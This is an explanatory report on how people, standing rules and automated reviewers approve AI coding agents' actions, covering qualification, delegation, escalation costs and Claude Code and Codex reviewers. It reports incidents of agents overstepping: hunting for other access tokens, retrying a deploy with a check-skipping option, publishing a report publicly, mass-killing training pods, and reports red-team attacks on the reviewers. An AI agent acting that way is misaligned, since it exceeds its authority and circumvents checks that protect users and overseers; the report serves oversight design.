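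*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) measures how often people approve unsafe requests and refuse legitimate ones, using equal numbers of each. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. With a prompt designed to show an action's consequences, they approved 24.2% and 85.8%. They refused many more unsafe requests with the second prompt, and seem to have refused slightly more legitimate ones too.

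Combining the two rates into one accuracy score would be a mistake. In the experiment, the new prompt raised accuracy from 68% to 81%. If people behaved the same way at work but only 5 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, the new prompt would lower their accuracy from 91% to 86%, because almost all of the score would come from harmless requests. A manager who looked only at accuracy would choose the old prompt, even though people using it approved more than half of the dangerous requests.

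The company should therefore keep the rates separate and decide how many wrongful refusals it can accept for each class. Refusing a harmless test run wastes a minute or two, but refusing an urgent security fix could leave the company open to attack.

### Qualification by class, expiry and retesting

A company doesn't need the same evidence for every class of action. It might start with something like this:

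| Class of action | Evidence needed | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files in one's own project | Ordinary job training | None |
| Installing outside software | Supervised practice and 5 seeded tests with no misses | Every 12 months |
| Granting cloud roles | An exam on the company's roles, supervised practice and 14 seeded tests with no misses | Every 6 months |
| Deleting live data | The same, with an exam on the database, plus a rehearsal of restoring it from a backup | Every 6 months |

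All of these tests should include harmless actions that closely resemble the harmful ones, with a limit on how many of them the approver may refuse. The numbers are judgement calls. A company that finds no decline in approvers' performance after six months can test less often, and one that finds a steep decline should test more often. US airport screeners have annual proficiency reviews, according to GAO, but cloud systems and agents probably change faster than the luggage screeners inspect, so approvers may need more frequent tests.

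When an approver's qualification expires, the approval software should send their requests to another qualified person. Each important class of action therefore needs at least two qualified approvers, or work will stop when the only one is ill.

Approvers should be retested before their qualification expires if the agent's model, its tools or the approval prompt changes. A new model may make mistakes that approvers haven't seen before, or make so few that approvers stop looking for them. The company can write a few tests based on the new model's known failures and give them to everyone who supervises it. New tools may allow a new class of action. If an agent that could only edit files gains the ability to send emails, a qualification to approve file edits doesn't cover the emails. A redesigned approval prompt is also a reason to retest, since the experiment with unsafe and legitimate requests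 suggests that the information on the screen can greatly affect what people approve.

After an approver misses a real dangerous request, the company should suspend their qualification for that class of request until they pass new tests, much as airports do with screeners who score badly. It should also test the other approvers on the same danger, because the person who missed the request had passed the company's tests, so the tests may have a gap.

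A long absence matters because the company's systems and rules may have changed in the meantime. Someone who returns after six months of parental leave may correctly remember what a role used to allow but not know that it has since changed.

Retests need cases that the approver has not seen before. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's automated reviewer and shared some of its successful attacks so that Anthropic could improve it. Apollo then tested the reviewer again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. People might likewise focus so much on the danger they missed last time that they overlook another, so a retest should also include some dangers that they used to catch.

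### How juniors learn when agents do the easy work

Many engineers learn what commands do by running them, often on small jobs that senior engineers don't want. If agents take over those jobs, juniors will have fewer chances to learn, and in a few years the company may struggle to find anyone who can judge the agents' requests. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that their "coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". A participant in the main experiment said AI might help them finish their work but often didn't help them learn.

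A company can give some of this work back to juniors, who could assign roles by hand in a practice account, or delete a test database and restore it from a backup. This is slower than letting an agent do it, but someone who has locked themselves out of a practice account will have a much better idea of what a role can do.

Juniors can also practise approving without having any authority. A junior sees the same request as a senior approver, writes down a decision and a reason, and only then sees what the senior decided. The senior may be wrong, or may have approved the request without reading it, so seeded requests with known answers are better practice. The Singapore participants caught more defects after seeing their first results, which is some evidence that this kind of feedback helps.

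The first qualifications should cover actions that are easy to undo. A junior who approves the wrong change to a test system can find out what happened and fix it, which is useful preparation for approving changes to a live one. The company should keep practice requests out of the qualification tests so that a junior can't pass by remembering the answers.

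## When approval is delegated to colleagues, standing rules or automated reviewers

Few approvers can answer every request themselves. They go on holiday and get tired of clicking, and some agents run overnight. Delegation means passing the power to approve to another person, a rule or a program. An engineer delegates by asking a colleague to cover for them, as does a developer by clicking "don't ask again" on an approval prompt.

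Delegating approval transfers authority but not competence. An engineer who understands cloud roles can quickly give a colleague the right to approve them, but that doesn't teach the colleague how they work.

### Five conditions for valid delegation

A delegation is valid if it meets five conditions:

- It has a stated scope, such as read-only roles in the billing account.
- The recipient is competent to judge the requests in that scope.
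- It expires on a set date or when the task ends.
- A record shows who delegated what, and which decisions followed.
- A named person stays answerable for the results and can withdraw the delegation.

The last condition matters most when the recipient isn't a person. If a rule lets an agent delete customer records, whoever wrote the rule or left it in place has to explain the loss to the customers and correct the rule.

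### Colleagues

Suppose the engineer who approves cloud roles takes two weeks off and asks a colleague to "look after my approvals", without setting a scope or an end date. A better arrangement would let the colleague approve read-only roles in the billing account until 14 August and send everything else to the head of the cloud team. The colleague should already be qualified to approve that class of request. The software should end the arrangement automatically, because the engineer may well forget.

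The engineer shouldn't lend the colleague their login, because the log would then attribute the colleague's role approvals to the engineer, who is on holiday. The colleague is responsible for each decision, and the engineer is responsible for choosing the colleague and setting the scope. During the two weeks, someone else needs to handle requests from the colleague's own agent to maintain the separation of duties.

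In a shared queue, requests go to a group and any member can answer them. This works well when people are absent, but no particular person is responsible for a request that goes unanswered. It also lets a user who is refused ask someone else. Suppose five people each catch 80% of dangerous requests, their mistakes are independent, and a user resubmits a request until somebody approves it. All five will refuse a dangerous request only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the queue stops far fewer dangerous requests than any one member would alone. Software can prevent this by assigning each request to one qualified person and attaching any earlier refusal to it.

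A delegate generally shouldn't be able to delegate again. The engineer knew what the colleague could judge when choosing them, but may never have heard of the contractor the colleague asks to fill in for an afternoon. If a company allows it, the contractor should need the same qualification, and the colleague shouldn't be able to pass on a wider scope or a later end date than they received.

A version of this problem occurs when an agent starts a second agent, called a subagent, and gives it instructions. Those instructions look like the user's own to a program that reviews the subagent, even if the user never asked for anything of the kind. Anthropic therefore has its automated reviewer check the task before the subagent starts, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user said. Similarly, a company can show a human delegate the original request instead of the last person's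 summary of it.

### "Allow any Python command"

A standing permission is a rule that allows a class of actions in advance, so nobody is asked to approve each one. Rules for coding agents usually match the opening words of a command, which makes them easy to write but hard to judge.

| Standing permission | What can run without a request |
|---|---|
| `npm test` | Whatever the project currently lists under "test" |
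| Any command that starts with `python` | Any program written in Python |
| Any shell command | Almost anything the user could type |
| Bypass mode | Almost any action with any of the agent's tools |

The Python rule is roughly as broad as the two below it, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords, send data over the internet or start other commands. In the billing case, an agent could assign the administrator role from a short Python script without triggering an approval prompt. The only remaining limits are the sandbox, if there is one, and the permissions of the account the agent is using.

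Standing rules seem to be common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some Bash commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It isn't clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who had written a rule had allowed almost everything, or shares of only those who had written rules, which would mean that about 24% of active users had done so.

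A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, though rules that forbid an action still apply. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command. That figure is less informative because it includes both users who only wanted to stop approving `npm test` and users who let the agent do anything.

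*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards switched off.

Narrow rules are better, but Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that they can still allow a destructive option or script path that their author didn't anticipate. Rules that match commands also can't express many of the limits people care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives the example of "never commit secrets", which depends on a file's contents, not its name or location. It compares the security rules that developers write in an agent's instruction file with the software's built-in controls. An automated classifier estimated that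 these controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, and human annotators' labels pointed to a share well below that.

Whoever writes a standing permission has to judge every future case in advance, because the rule itself can't assess them. That's reasonable for listing the files in a folder, which does the same harmless thing each time, but not for running Python, which can do something different each time. Many rules also lack an end date, so one written for a Friday afternoon's work can still apply a year later. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. This would at least help people find the old ones.

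### Why people hand over approval

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether others recognised the same habits. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it.

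The researchers conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A developer who has approved 50 deletions may want the agent to delete files freely, or may just have been in a hurry. A product that turned those approvals into a standing permission could be basing a rule on decisions the developer made without paying attention.

Some practitioners had delegated more deliberately, giving the agent blanket approval but keeping credentials, sensitive code or particular commands off limits. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, 56.1% would never grant administrator rights on their machine, and 22.4% refused blanket permission altogether. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. A rule allowing all reading is sensible for most files, but it would also let the agent read any that contain passwords.

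People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

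Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This may be right, but the interruptions aren't good evidence that people were catching dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The two trends are also averages, so they don't show that the users who stopped approving also interrupted more. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after ten.

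Supervision was also less common on more complex tasks. Among companies and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Yan tested whether people could delegate better if the rules were in plain English. In the experiment that simulated a day of email, travel and purchases, 35 participants chose in advance "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than participants who reviewed each action individually.

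Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so because of an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 at the time. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision instead of delegating it. Participants may have relaxed because they had already set some rules, but the experiment compared whole designs and can't isolate the reason. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

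### How automated reviewers decide

An automated reviewer can judge each action as it comes up, which a standing permission can't do. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use a separate AI model for this.

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except broad ones such as the Python rule, which it suspends while auto mode is on. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewer.

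The reviewer compares the action with a list of blocks. Hard blocks, such as the one on sending company secrets to an outside site, apply whatever the user has said. Soft blocks cover actions such as a force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of a shared project. A soft block doesn't apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user specifically asked for it. According to Anthropic, a user who says "force-push this branch" has authorised a force-push, but one who says "clean up the repo" hasn't. In the billing case, the user had asked for read-only access, which didn't authorise an administrator role.

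This design most often fails at judging consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission for it. For example, it might treat one earlier approval as covering a similar but more destructive action. Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

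Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent acts freely inside it, and the reviewer considers only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

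In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of prompt injections of the main kinds. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues treat the approval figure as a measure of usability. It doesn't measure accuracy, because some of those users may have clicked yes without reading, and a reviewer that agreed with them would repeat any mistakes they made.

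The two companies disagree about how much the reviewer should see. Claude Code's reviewer normally sees only the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's commands. Claude Code withholds the agent's prose and also the contents of files the agent has read, in case those files contain hostile text. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's messages and relevant results. It can also look things up, though it rarely does.

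Before approving `make clean`, the Codex reviewer could in principle open the Makefile to see what "clean" deletes, while Claude Code's reviewer would usually have to judge the command without seeing the file. However, Anthropic found that its reviewer caught fewer overeager actions when it received extra material, so more evidence evidently doesn't help if some of it comes from the agent under review.

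### After a refusal

When either reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal and can look for a safer approach. Both companies tell it not to work around the block and set a limit in case it keeps trying.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens then | A person gets approval prompts again | Codex stops the turn |
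| How a person overrides a refusal | Asks for the exact action, or marks it for retry in a list | Picks the action from a list, for one retry |
| Limits on the override | Hard blocks remain while auto mode is on | The reviewer checks the retry and can refuse again |

Claude Code handles unattended runs differently, since there may be nobody to ask. An earlier version ended the run at the limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action. This is convenient for an overnight job, although it lets the agent keep trying things all night.

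The Codex override comes close to meeting all five conditions. It covers one exact action, expires after one retry, leaves a record and is chosen by a person. It doesn't check whether that person is competent, but the reviewer can refuse again.

Claude Code's list of refused actions shows the agent's description of a shell command, and the person has to go back to the conversation to find the command itself. A finance manager could therefore mark "Grant billing access" for retry without seeing the word "administrator" in the command.

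A user can also get past a hard block by leaving auto mode and approving the action at an ordinary prompt. Developers can override a company's soft block by adding a personal exception. To set a limit that no user can lift, a company has to put a deny rule in the settings that its administrators control. Claude Code checks this rule before it consults the reviewer, and applies it in every mode.

### Harm in real sessions

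Anthropic compared automated and manual approval in real use during May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded the sessions for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those approved manually contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

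These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend partly on how many other sessions were flagged. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, 12 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged those 12 and 178 others in the manual group, 6.3% of the flagged sessions would involve serious harm. If they flagged the 12 and 488 others in the auto mode group, the figure would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though the amount of harm was the same. Anthropic doesn't give the counts that would rule this out.

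The users weren't randomly assigned either. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so the people using it had chosen it, and they may have been more careful or had different work. Auto mode also suspends broad standing permissions, which could explain some of the difference, rather than the reviewer making better decisions than people. The comparison is still useful because it involves real work, but it's weaker evidence than the experiment in which the program caught 89% of dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%.

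Tests by outside organisations mostly concern deliberate attacks. Apollo Research's synthetic attacks got past Claude Code's reviewer 12% of the time before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile text could hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

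The zero is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Even with all approvals bypassed, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models, which is less than one in 720. The Codex result is more informative, because 19.03% of attempts succeeded without Auto-review. Auto-review seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published these results.

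A more independent test, AmPermBench, produced less favorable results. Yan reports that automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. This fits with the trouble Anthropic's reviewer has judging consent.

### Should a program replace the first approver?

Replacing the person with an automated reviewer seems right for most requests from a coding agent. The reviewer reads every command and doesn't get tired. In practice, the alternative is often a Python rule or bypass mode rather than a careful colleague, and almost any reviewer is better than those.

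The case for keeping a human approver depends on who the approver is. No experiment has compared these programs with a qualified approver who knows the system, sees a handful of requests a day and has time to read them. Such a person might do better, especially on requests where the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it advises reviewing high-stakes production changes personally.

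A company can follow that advice with an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt for a particular kind of action even in auto mode. But Claude Code applies the rule before the action reaches the automated reviewer, so a person decides instead. If that person clicks yes out of habit, the company has replaced a fairly good reviewer with a very poor one for the actions it cares about most. An "ask" rule therefore only makes sense if the prompt goes to someone qualified who will read it.

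Automated review also works best when there are firm limits on what the agent can do. Inside OpenAI, Codex has to run in a sandbox, and a network policy blocks some destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If the reviewer makes a mistake, these controls can still limit the consequences.

Someone also has to be accountable for the program. That person should decide which actions it may approve, read its refusals, and test it again when its vendor changes the model. This is easy to neglect because auto mode is now Claude Code's default starting mode on every plan. A company that installs an update may have delegated thousands of decisions without anyone deciding to, although its administrators can switch auto mode off.

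### The person who receives only the hard cases

If a program handles the first review, a person sees very few requests. In OpenAI's illustration, 3 of 10,000 actions reached the user. At that rate, an engineer whose agent takes 500 actions a working day would get about three requests a month.

If an automated reviewer sends a person only the actions it has blocked, and that happens three times a month, fatigue should not be a problem, since anybody can find ten minutes for each request. But the person never sees the dangerous actions the reviewer allowed, so they can correct only its wrongful refusals.

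The requests that still reach a person are also far more likely to be dangerous than the ones people are used to. If 5 in 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the reviewer stops 83% of those and 0.4% of the harmless ones, as in Anthropic's early tests, it will stop about four dangerous actions and four harmless ones. An approver who says yes out of habit after years of routine prompts would be wrong about half the time.

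People don't seem to adjust automatically when a model has already filtered out the safer requests. Yan's participants still allowed nearly half of the overreach in that situation. Approvers can undo much of the reviewer's benefit if they treat a blocked action as an obstacle to their work.

The person therefore needs more competence than the ordinary approver whom the automated reviewer replaced. They have to know what the user meant, which is the reviewer's weakest area, and understand the system well enough to suggest a safer action. They also have to work out why the reviewer objected, though Claude Code often gives only a short label as the reason. An agent that has had three actions refused may be trying the same thing by another route, so the person needs to look at its earlier attempts.

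Three requests a month is too little practice to build or keep that competence. Seeded tests can supply more, especially pairs in which the reviewer was right to stop one action and wrong to stop the other. The person could also check some of the powerful actions the reviewer allowed, such as creating new cloud roles. This would keep them familiar with ordinary requests and give the company a chance to find actions the reviewer should have stopped.

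Most products still send these cases to whoever started the agent. In the billing case, the program would refuse the administrator role, but the finance manager would see the refusal and could leave auto mode and click yes. The company could prevent that with a deny rule on administrator roles, and the manager would then have to ask the cloud team for access.

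## Which requests count as unusual enough to escalate

Deny rules cover only a few requests. For the rest, the approver has to notice when a request needs someone else's judgement and escalate it. Telling approvers to escalate anything "unusual" is vague, because the word can mean at least five things, some of which are poor reasons to call a specialist.

### Five meanings of "unusual"

In its simplest sense, "unusual" means rare, but a rare request can still be routine maintenance. For example, an agent that looks after a website may ask once a year to renew the site's security certificate, using a command the approver may never have seen before.

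A request can also be unusual because it doesn't fit the task. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other access tokens. Programmers open those files all the time, but nobody had asked this agent to look for tokens, and any it found might have been issued for different work.

Other requests stand out because their effects are severe or permanent. A user may ask an agent to delete customer records that are past their legal retention period. Even if the company does this every month, a wrong date could destroy records it still needs.

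The severity of a command depends on what it affects, not on how alarming it looks. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, labelled 125 agent actions by hand and deliberately included some that only look dangerous, such as `rm -rf node_modules`. `rm -rf` deletes a folder and its contents without asking, but the `node_modules` folder holds outside packages that the programmer can download again.

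Sometimes the approver doesn't understand the request. Turan's collection includes deletion commands disguised in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits that few people could read. Often, though, whether a request is understood depends on who the approver is, as it did with the administrator role in the billing case.

Finally, a request can look ordinary on its own but be unusual given what came before it. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a command to deploy new code failed an automatic check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check. Someone who saw only the second command might take it for a normal release.

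According to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), a program that can decline to answer may do so because it has seen little or nothing like the case before, or because the case is ambiguous. An approver can often deal with an unfamiliar command by reading its documentation. But documentation won't clarify an ambiguous instruction like "clean up old branches", so the approver has to find out what the user meant.

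### Why rarity is a poor trigger

Many harmless requests are rare, so rarity alone is a poor trigger for escalation, even though software can detect it by counting. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. Half of the dangerous ones use a command that is new to the agent, as do a quarter of the harmless ones. Escalating every new command would send a specialist about 2,500 requests, only 5 of them dangerous.

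Now suppose half of the dangerous requests ask for more access than the task needs, but only 1% of the harmless ones do. Escalating those would send the specialist about 105 requests. Five of them would be dangerous, the same number as before, for about a twenty-fourth of the work. These numbers are invented, but the usefulness of any sign depends on how much more often it appears in dangerous requests than in harmless ones.

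An action can also become common without becoming safer, such as publishing files on a public site after an approver has let an agent do it a few times. Running `make clean` is common from the start, but it can be dangerous in the wrong workspace.

A new kind of request deserves a closer look because the company has no record of how often it goes wrong. That's a good reason for the approver to look up the command and for somebody to write a rule about it, but it isn't enough reason to interrupt a specialist.

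### The public report and the training jobs

Besides the billing role, Anthropic describes two other actions that its automated reviewer stopped. One was the attempt to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The user then got a prompt to choose what to do next.

Publishing on such a site isn't rare, and most approvers would understand the command, but they should have stopped when they saw the destination. The user wanted the report on an internal drive, and a public site would let anyone read it. Deleting the page afterwards wouldn't remove copies people had already made. Anthropic doesn't say whether the report was confidential, but an approver would have had no reason to assume it wasn't.

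The failed upload is also a warning sign, because an agent that has just hit an obstacle may be about to work around it. An approver who missed the failure could still have seen where the report was being sent. Anthropic now has its reviewer check whether a code upload is going to a public, private or trusted destination, since the same command can be routine in one case and a leak in another.

The other action came during a long session, when an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

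Engineers routinely kill frozen processes, but the scale of this command and the fact that the jobs were still running should have made an approver stop. A training job that stops halfway loses at least the work done since it last saved its progress.

The approver might not have seen how many targets a command affects, because a short command can select them with a pattern that could match 2 pods or 2,000. To find out, the approver would have to make the agent list the matches before approving the command.

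Even an action on a single target can warrant escalation if the target belongs to someone else. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

An approver should probably respond differently to the two cases. They can refuse to let the agent publish the report and tell it to try the internal drive again, which takes a few minutes. But if some of the pods do need clearing, a refusal leaves the problem unsolved, so someone who runs the cluster should decide which processes can be stopped.

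### Where developers want agents to stop

In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

The most common reason they gave for intervening was that an agent had misunderstood the task, and 54% had stepped in because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 35% had stepped in because it was about to change files it shouldn't touch, and about the same share had done so over risky commands.

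Developers also tended to want check-ins for problems they had already run into. Of those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. There was no significant link between intervening over risky commands and wanting any particular check-in. A company therefore shouldn't base its list of triggers only on what developers ask for, because someone can use agents for years without seeing the mistake that would do the most damage.

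Habits can get in the way too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026, draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. It describes four shortcuts that these developers used when they reviewed an agent's finished work. Each could hide something from a person who used it to approve actions:

| Shortcut | What it could hide from an approver |
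|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work | An action outside the plan, such as publishing the report |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Effects outside the code, such as a new cloud role |
| Skimming the agent's output and explanations | A small detail, such as a public address |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The approver's own lack of understanding |

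The right-hand column is an inference, because the developers were describing review after the fact. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and habits may have changed since.

Of the four, trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying for approvals, because people approve the agent's work when their lack of knowledge should lead them to ask for help. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," they said. Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, though the agents could both be making the same mistake.

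The developers rarely watched agents live. When they did, some relied on rough cues such as an unusually long run or a large number of turns. One said that after 30 minutes or an hour, an agent starts doing things it was never asked to do. The attempt to kill processes on 2,000 pods also came in a long session. Length is therefore a fair reason to read more carefully, but an approver can't use it to identify which request to stop.

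### Allow, refuse or escalate

Doctors who aren't sure whether a patient has a disease face a similar choice between treating, not treating, and ordering a test first. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when each option is best, as de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023). A test is worth ordering only if the result could change the decision. If the disease is very unlikely, even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, and if it's very likely, even a negative result wouldn't justify withholding it.

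Escalation works in much the same way, with the specialist as an imperfect test. The best choice depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the request would cause harm if allowed
- *L*, the loss if it does
- *B*, the cost of refusing a harmless request
- *c*, the cost of escalating, including the delay
- *d*, the specialist's catch rate
- *f*, the share of harmless requests that the specialist refuses

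The expected cost of each option is then:

allow = *p* × *L*

refuse = (1 − *p*) × *B*

escalate = *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Allowing a request causes a loss only if it's harmful, and refusing it causes a loss only if it's harmless. Escalating always causes a loss of *c*, and the other two terms are there because the specialist can still make either mistake.

Setting the cost of escalating equal to the cost of each alternative gives two thresholds. Escalating is cheaper than allowing when *p* is above:

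(*c* + *f* × *B*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *B*)

It is cheaper than refusing when *p* is below:

[(1 − *f*) × *B* − *c*] / [(1 − *f*) × *B* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

Suppose a harmful action would cost $100,000, a wrongful refusal $2,000 and an escalation $150. The specialist catches 90% of dangerous requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. The approver should then escalate any request whose probability of being dangerous is between about 0.28% (250 / 90,100) and 14.7% (1,750 / 11,900).

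| Probability of harm | Allow (dollars) | Refuse (dollars) | Escalate (dollars) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,998 | 260 | Allow |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,980 | 349 | Escalate |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1,900 | 745 | Escalate |
| 20% | 20,000 | 1,600 | 2,230 | Refuse |

The rule also shows why rarity was a poor test for escalation. In the invented example, 5 of about 2,500 new commands were dangerous, or 0.2%, which is too low to justify escalating. Among the requests for too much access, 5 of 105 were dangerous, or 4.8%, which is well inside the range.

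The range in which escalating is the cheapest option depends heavily on the cost of a wrongful refusal. If that cost falls from 2,000 dollars to 200, the range shrinks to between about 0.18% and 0.39%, and escalating saves at best about 20 dollars compared with either alternative. If escalating cost 170 dollars instead of 150, it would never be the cheapest option.

Refusing a coding agent's request often does little harm, so refusing and asking for a safer route is usually better than escalating. With the billing request, for example, the approver can refuse the administrator role and ask for a read-only one. They need the cloud team only if they can't judge the replacement, or if no narrower role is enough for the task.

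However, the calculation assumes that a refusal ends the danger. The agent may try another route, so the approver should judge its next request from scratch.

The range also depends on the size of the loss and the share of dangerous requests the specialist catches. If the loss were a million dollars and a wrongful refusal again cost 2,000 dollars, the range would run from about 0.03% to 1.7%, so the approver should both call a specialist and refuse at lower probabilities of danger. If the loss were 100,000 dollars, as before, but the specialist caught only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the range would run from about 1.8% to 2.0%, and escalating would rarely be worthwhile.

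### Nobody knows the probability of harm

An approver can't tell whether a command has a 0.2% or a 0.3% chance of causing harm, so the rule may seem useless in practice.

An approver's intuition about when to escalate could be as far from the calculated answer as doctors' intuitions about when to treat tuberculosis. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculations suggested treating some patients once the probability of disease reached about 2–3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. Doctors may feel worse about harm from an unnecessary treatment than about harm from a disease they left untreated. They may also be weighing things that the calculation leaves out.

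But the rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a program can decide whether to answer based only on which side of a threshold the probability is on. When a refusal has serious consequences, the range for escalating runs from about 1 in 360 to 1 in 7, so 1% and 10% lead to the same decision and a very rough guess will often do. When a refusal has only minor ones, the range is too narrow for anyone to judge whether a request falls within it, but then an approver who is in doubt can refuse.

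Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight AI models predict recorded decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking or a lender approved a loan. Each model then either acted on its prediction or passed the case to a person, and the researchers used these choices to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

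The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on spotting toxic comments. Telling it how serious a mistake would be and giving it more time to reason raised the share of its escalation decisions that were correct from 64.7% to 87.1%. Newer models exist, and predicting a cancellation is quite different from running a command, but a company would still have to test its own agent before relying on the agent's confidence.

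People may not agree on the risk either. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Human reviewers might agree more or less.

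A company can't avoid the guess by escalating everything, either. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When this reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received 64% of the actions. The result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, so it shows only what could happen with real reviewers.

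The company can estimate *p* better than the approver because it can use its records. If it rechecks 1,000 past requests for cloud roles and finds 5 that granted too much access, about 0.5% is a sensible starting point for that class. It can do the calculation once, when nobody is waiting, and give approvers the result as a rule.

### A short list of triggers

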